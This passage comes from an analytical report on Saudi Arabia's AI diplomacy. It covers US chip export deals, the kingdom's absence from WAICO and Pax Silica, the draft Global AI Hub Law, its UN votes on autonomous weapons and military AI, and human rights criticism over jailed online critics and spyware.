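Saudi Arabia's other documented AI contacts are far less substantial. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA president engages with global digital leaders at UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), a press notice, reports that Alghamdi met the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in November 2023 and also held talks with the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen. The notice does not mention a signed text, specific commitments or a result from either meeting.

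The only source for Alghamdi's meeting with Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in Geneva in July 2026 is again a press notice. In a round of meetings that also included the heads of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's digital work, Alghamdi discussed governance frameworks and the ethical use of AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*. He also invited the officials to the UNESCO forum Riyadh was about to host. Here the governance work did help Saudi Arabia make diplomatic contacts, since a UNESCO event gives a European minister an easier reason to visit than a chip order would.

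Alswaha met his counterparts from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados at the same gathering. They "explored prospects" for partnership in AI, digital infrastructure and training, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva* (2026). The ministry did not announce an agreement, a budget or a date for further talks.

In the Saudi account, Alswaha's 2025 plans with France's INRIA are also still being discussed. Some of these meetings may have led to agreements that neither side publicised. But of all these contacts, only the American partnership has named signatories, an official statement from both sides and a practical result, an export licence. It is also the one that deals directly with chips, as the chips-first reading predicts.

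### China and the choice between two camps

China is the difficult partner because Saudi Arabia wants American chips but also has Chinese suppliers. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, markets a cloud region in Saudi Arabia on a page cited in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

China is clearly the main concern behind the published American conditions, although they do not name it. The White House wrote of "foreign influence", and the Commerce Department wrote only of security and reporting. Soliman's memo says that the Gulf deals should steer emerging markets away from Chinese technology. The published conditions apply to HUMAIN as the buyer of the chips and do not ban Chinese equipment elsewhere in the kingdom, so a Saudi ministry could perhaps keep using a Chinese cloud while HUMAIN avoids Chinese technology. The unpublished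 terms may be stricter.

Saudi Arabia has not joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO plans to train people in developing countries, match suppliers of AI with those who need it, and support the UN's work. It also stresses national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". These stated aims are close to what Saudi Arabia asks for at the UN, and any state can join.

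Yet Saudi Arabia is not among the 37 WAICO members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a list that includes Oman, Iran, Pakistan and Indonesia. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry later counted 38 founding members, but does not identify the extra one. If Saudi leaders cared only about sovereignty and access for the Global South, joining WAICO would be an obvious choice. Staying out suggests that they did not want to annoy Washington, although they may also see little need for another organisation when they already belong to GPAI and the UN bodies.

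Saudi Arabia does not appear among the members of Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips. This complicates the simplest version of the chips-first reading, which would put the country in the American camp. Seven countries signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Semafor's *Global powers target Gulf AI collaborations* (2025) noted that Saudi Arabia was not invited, even though it had just agreed with the United States to build a rare earth refinery.

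Saudi Arabia's neighbours moved faster. Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica in early 2026, and Bahrain signed a statement on AI at the group's June summit, though it was not yet a member, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The Emirati company G42 had offered to track American chips continuously so that Washington could check where they were and who was using them. In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar, but not Saudi Arabia, were among ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, as Combs reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

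Riyadh probably lost little in the short term by not signing. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the June summit, and notes criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused. The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Saudi Arabia also has minerals and AI agreements with the United States, and got its chip licence before Pax Silica existed.

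Still, the UAE's approach may be working. In July 2026 the US relaxed export restrictions on the UAE, giving approved organisations easier access to Nvidia chips, Hancock reported. Membership of Pax Silica may not be the reason, since the UAE also has a much larger joint data centre project with American companies. But a government that put chips above everything else would have had good reason to press for membership. Saudi Arabia has either tried to join without success or values some freedom to deal with China, and the public record does not show which.

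### The Global AI Hub Law

The draft Global AI Hub Law is the kingdom's most unusual attempt to attract foreign computing. It builds on the idea of a data embassy, a data centre that stands in one country but operates under another's law. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such arrangement in 2017, according to *A new framework for data embassies*, a guide to the draft by the law firm Reed Smith. The Saudi version would also cover private companies' data, and it provides for three types of hub, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

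Suppose Kenya wanted to keep a copy of its tax records in Riyadh. The two governments would agree to treat the servers as a hub, with Kenya as the "guest country". Kenyan law would then govern the records, and Kenyan authorities would decide who may see them. Kenya would gain a backup safe from a flood or coup at home, and computing power it might not be able to afford to build. Saudi Arabia would gain a paying customer and some diplomatic weight. The main purpose of such hubs, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, is to encourage foreign investment in Saudi data centres by assuring owners that their data can stay under their home country's jurisdiction.

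The assurance has limits. The Saudi Council of Ministers could end an arrangement on grounds of safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country broke down. The law's protections would then continue for 120 days, or longer if the notice allowed, so that the data could move elsewhere, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is reasonable for a small archive but could be uncomfortably short for a government that runs its hospitals or pensions from the hub. The servers, power and cables would remain on Saudi territory throughout, so the protections would depend on the kingdom's willingness to uphold them in a crisis.

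Before the American deals of May 2025, political analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that the draft law would let Saudi Arabia obtain AI chips then under US export restrictions. The logic is that US regulators might worry less about an American company if its Saudi servers stayed under American law. However, a rule about whose courts control the data does not determine who can physically reach the chips, which matters a great deal to export officials.

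The United States approved HUMAIN's chip purchases while the law was still under review. The regulator, CST, held a month-long public consultation from 14 April 2025, and the law would take effect 60 days after its publication in the official gazette. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reports that it was still under review in June 2026, seven months after the US approval, though this is a blog and so a weak source for the law's status. The bill therefore looks more like a way to find customers for the chips than a way to obtain them, which still fits the view that Saudi Arabia wants governance rules that are good for business.

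### Can a country want both chips and fair rules?

One reply is that the two aims are compatible. Most governments want both secure supplies and fair rules, and a country with few chips has more reason than most to complain about how they are shared out. Saudi Arabia was also arguing for a broader set of voices in AI governance before the American deals. In December 2023, about a year and a half before Nvidia announced HUMAIN's first order, Soliman's *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape* (2023) credited the kingdom with presenting the views of the G20's non-Western members. Soliman also linked this to the kingdom's plans to develop large language models at home, so he did not treat principle and interest as conflicting.

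The US does not seem to have asked for ethics commitments in return for chips, which is another difficulty for the chips-first reading. The published conditions were investment, security cooperation and protection from foreign influence, and ICAIRE adds little to any of these. If Saudi governance language has a commercial use, it is more likely to be in persuading European ministers, UN agencies and governments that are deciding where to keep their data.

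Saudi Arabia has also backed the Scientific Panel, which the US opposes, and took part in the Global Dialogue. This is weak evidence that it cares about more than its export licence, because its actions probably didn't put the licence at risk. None of the published American conditions depends on how the kingdom behaves at the UN. Its response to a UN proposal that it liked but that threatened its chip supply would be stronger evidence, but it has not yet had to make that choice in public.

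## The critics' case: UN votes, autonomous weapons and human rights

Critics of Saudi AI diplomacy argue that the kingdom endorses principles that require nothing of it and holds back when a text could limit the state. Their evidence comes from UN voting records and from human rights organisations, which cite cases of people whom the authorities jailed or allegedly spied on because of what they said online.

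The critics' argument is strongest on weapons and policing, where AI most directly gives a government power over people. Declarations like Bletchley require little of a country that doesn't build frontier models, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would apply to the Saudi armed forces, and a firm rule against using AI to track critics would apply to the police.

### The voting record

All 193 UN member states sit on the General Assembly's main committees. The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second with economic development. A text that passes in committee goes to the full Assembly for a second decision. These resolutions do not bind governments, so a country that abstains avoids no legal duty but passes up an easy chance to show support.

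| Date | Body | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Saudi vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
| December 2024 | General Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Unclear |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Abstained |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | For in committee, not against in the Assembly |
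| February 2026 | General Assembly | Appointing the Scientific Panel | 117–2–2 | For, or did not vote |
| October 2026 | First Committee | Autonomous weapons | 163 in favour | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Second Committee | AI governance | 79–57–47 | Unclear |

The 2024 total comes from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, which does not name the 15 abstainers. The October 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Saudi Arabia abstained before 2024 and between 2024 and 2026, but this does not establish that it abstained in either of those years, since states can change their votes, as the United Arab Emirates did over the same period.

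### Autonomous weapons

The First Committee approved the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports that the resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise. Arab states were divided, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstaining and Egypt voting in favour. Egypt's representative told the committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

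The 2025 resolution went a little further, asking the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms, to work towards completing the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, "with a view to future negotiations". Saudi Arabia abstained alongside Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland and Türkiye, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

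The other five members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including the UAE, had all voted for the text in committee. The committee also voted separately on three operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants done. The roll-calls in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) also show that Saudi Arabia abstained on all three. One of the three received no votes against, and Saudi Arabia was among only ten countries that abstained on it.

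The critics' best evidence from the UN is that Saudi Arabia's closest neighbours supported the text, even though they have similar security worries and also buy most of their advanced weapons abroad. Saudi Arabia is also not simply copying Washington's position, because the United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one, while Saudi Arabia abstained both times.

Saudi Arabia did not explain its abstention in the 2025 committee debate. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes explanations from China and Iran, which also abstained, but none from Saudi Arabia or the Arab Group. The Arab Group did explain its position on several other drafts that session, including those on chemical weapons and nuclear verification. The vote alone does not show whether the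 kingdom objects to a treaty, the forum or particular wording.

The kingdom's caution about arms control also extends beyond AI. In the same session it abstained on at least four paragraphs of a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, while the other five GCC states voted for them. These abstentions weaken the idea that Saudi Arabia has a special policy of avoiding limits on AI, but fit the broader criticism that the kingdom is slow to support limits on its own military choices.

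The talks on an agreement continue in Geneva. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the existing draft text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the November conference, governments agreed to keep talking for two more years, and many wanted a new treaty, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The aim is to have rules by 2028, but it was unclear whether they would be legally binding because of opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

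Press accounts of the conference do not mention a Saudi statement or blame Saudi Arabia for the weak result. If the kingdom has reservations about a treaty, it has so far been able to leave public opposition to bigger military powers.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Saudi Arabia's second abstention of December 2025, on a resolution about military AI, is harder to explain as an attempt to avoid limits, because the resolution contained so few. It did not require any government to give up a weapon or disclose a programme. Its main decision was to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments could discuss a report by the secretary-general, existing and new proposals for rules, and next steps.

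Saudi Arabia was one of five countries that abstained on the resolution, along with Argentina, Belarus, Iran and Nicaragua. No other GCC state abstained or voted against it. In committee, Saudi Arabia also abstained on all seven operative paragraphs put to separate votes. The United States opposed the resolution as a whole but voted for one of those paragraphs, which passed by 149 votes to none.

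A critic could reply that early discussions shape later rules, so a government that dislikes the likely rules has reason to withhold support from the discussions. That is possible, but Saudi Arabia again did not explain its vote. The abstention shows little more than a lack of enthusiasm for even a modest UN process on military AI.

Saudi Arabia took a different position on nuclear weapons. In the First Committee, it voted for a text proposed by Mexico on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. The Assembly later adopted the text, which demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia was not among the nine countries that voted against it in the Assembly.

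All six GCC states supported the resolution in committee. The United States, Britain, France and Russia opposed it, and China abstained. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes this resolution and the one on military AI as pioneering efforts to understand how AI will affect warfare.

The nuclear vote partly supports the critics, because Saudi Arabia has no nuclear weapons and the demand therefore limits only other countries. But it also shows that the kingdom will support a firm demand for human control and will disagree with Washington on a security question in the same autumn that it signed an AI partnership there, so its interest in obtaining chips clearly did not determine every vote.

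### The Scientific Panel and the Russian draft

Critics have less to fault in Saudi Arabia's voting record on civilian AI, partly because there are few recorded votes. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on non-military AI without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China led the second, on helping countries build AI capacity. It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia sponsored either.

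The American text calls on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. Saudi Arabia could have asked for a vote and abstained, as it did on weapons, but it let the text pass. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, though joining a consensus on a non-binding text takes little commitment.

In August 2025, the Assembly also created the Scientific Panel without a vote. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

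Saudi Arabia therefore either voted for the appointments or did not vote. It may well not have voted, since only 121 of the 193 members recorded votes. Its diplomats' later statements are stronger evidence of its public support for the panel than this vote.

The Second Committee's draft of November 2026, which Russia introduced, was much more divisive. The text backs the UN as a forum for governments to discuss civilian AI and development, and also covers support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

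Russia's deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, described the resolution in more political terms. He said its supporters wanted a digital future free of dictates from a few countries and corporations, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026), a report on a Russian state news site. He also said that AI should not be a monopoly and that developing countries needed wider access to it.

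The opponents objected to the wording and the procedure more than to the general aim:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun.
- Britain said the vote itself showed that there was no consensus.

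Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate existing work.

The G77 did not vote as a bloc. It has more than 130 members, but only 79 countries in total voted in favour. Among its members, Paraguay voted against, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue. Cuba, also a member, spoke in favour of giving developing countries a say in the rules.

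The news accounts do not give Saudi Arabia's vote. The vote matters because the draft included two things Saudi diplomats ask for, a central role for the UN and wider access to AI, but the country that licenses Saudi Arabia's chips openly opposed it. Chumakov's argument resembles Saudi speeches, but that is not evidence of how Riyadh voted. Mexico, for instance, supported the draft but warned that it should respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to the panel and the dialogue.

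### Prison terms, surveillance and the Riyadh forum

Human rights organisations have paid more attention to how Saudi Arabia treats people who speak online than to its UN votes. Human Rights Watch publicised the case of Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher whom a Saudi court sentenced to death in July 2023 over posts on X and activity on YouTube. His two anonymous X accounts had a total of ten followers. An appeals court overturned the death sentence in August 2024, and judges sentenced him to 30 years in prison the following month.

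In 2022, a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison, largely for tweets supporting imprisoned activists. Courts later shortened the sentence, and the authorities released her in February 2025.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman responded to criticism of al-Ghamdi's death sentence in a Fox News interview in September 2023. He acknowledged the sentence, said he was ashamed of it, and blamed bad laws that he said the government was changing. He also said he could not tell a judge to ignore the law. The later decision not to execute al-Ghamdi gives this reply some support, but 30 years in prison for posts that almost nobody read is still an extreme punishment. The crown prince also has more power to change the law than almost any other head of government, and he chairs SDAIA, the agency that presents Saudi AI ethics abroad.

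Some of the evidence on Saudi surveillance comes from outside the kingdom. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent after he passed on information about users. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded in 2018 that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, with the spyware Pegasus. In July 2021 a Saudi official denied that any entity in the kingdom had used such software to monitor calls and said that Saudi policy did not condone the practice. The general denial did not address Citizen Lab's technical findings.

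None of these cases proves that Saudi authorities used AI to find or punish critics. Abouammo had ordinary access to company records, and Pegasus is a hacking tool. The cases matter to AI policy because language models and face recognition make it much easier to search large numbers of posts, calls and images. A government that already jails people with ten followers could use these tools to find many more of them.

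In December 2024, Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society. Human rights was one of that year's themes. Amnesty International called on Saudi Arabia to free people imprisoned for online expression before the delegates arrived. It argued that open debate about the internet is difficult in a country where local participants could go to prison for joining in.

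The government usually responds to such criticism by saying that the country is reforming. When the UN Human Rights Council reviewed Saudi Arabia's record in January 2024, Hala al-Tuwaijri, who heads the official Saudi Human Rights Commission, pointed to legal changes under Vision 2030. Some of these changes are substantial, particularly for women's employment and travel, but they do not address Amnesty's objection, which was about speech. The strongest defence of holding the forum in Riyadh is probably that it let foreign critics raise these cases in Saudi Arabia, but that did little for Saudis who could not safely do the same.

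### How cultural exceptions weaken rights

The Arab Group's request that AI ethics take account of "cultural specificities" is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when the same phrase qualifies a right that protects people from their own government.

Suppose a UN draft said that governments must not use AI to identify peaceful critics, and a delegation asked to add "in accordance with national laws and values". Each government would then decide what the ban meant. A country whose law treats criticism of its rulers as terrorism could scan social media for critics, arrest them and still claim to comply.

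Saudi Arabia has used a similar exception before. When it ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it declared that it had no obligation to observe any terms that conflicted with Islamic law. Several European governments objected that such a broad reservation made it unclear what the kingdom had accepted. Saudi Arabia has also not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects free expression. National law and voluntary principles therefore matter more there than in countries that have joined.

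The sovereignty argument weakens rights in a different way, by limiting who may check whether a state respects them. If AI policy is entirely a matter for each state, a foreign government or UN expert who asks about a surveillance system is interfering, whatever the system does. Saudi Arabia is not alone in using this argument. The American delegate who opposed the Scientific Panel began her objection "with sovereignty in mind". Sovereignty can also protect people, for instance when a government stops a foreign company from collecting its citizens' data.

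Saudi Arabia replies that countries should fit common principles to their own cultures, which is close to what the UN has accepted since the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. Governments there agreed to bear national and cultural differences in mind, but also that every state must protect all human rights whatever its political or cultural system, so those differences do not excuse a failure to protect them. The Arab Group's statement mentions both human rights and national values but does not specify which should prevail when they conflict.

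Saudi Arabia has accepted at least one clear limit on AI through UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which says that governments and others should not use it for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). The recommendation is voluntary, but advising governments on it is part of ICAIRE's job. The centre could answer the critics far better than another declaration would if it assessed the AI systems that Saudi police and security agencies use and published the assessment in full.
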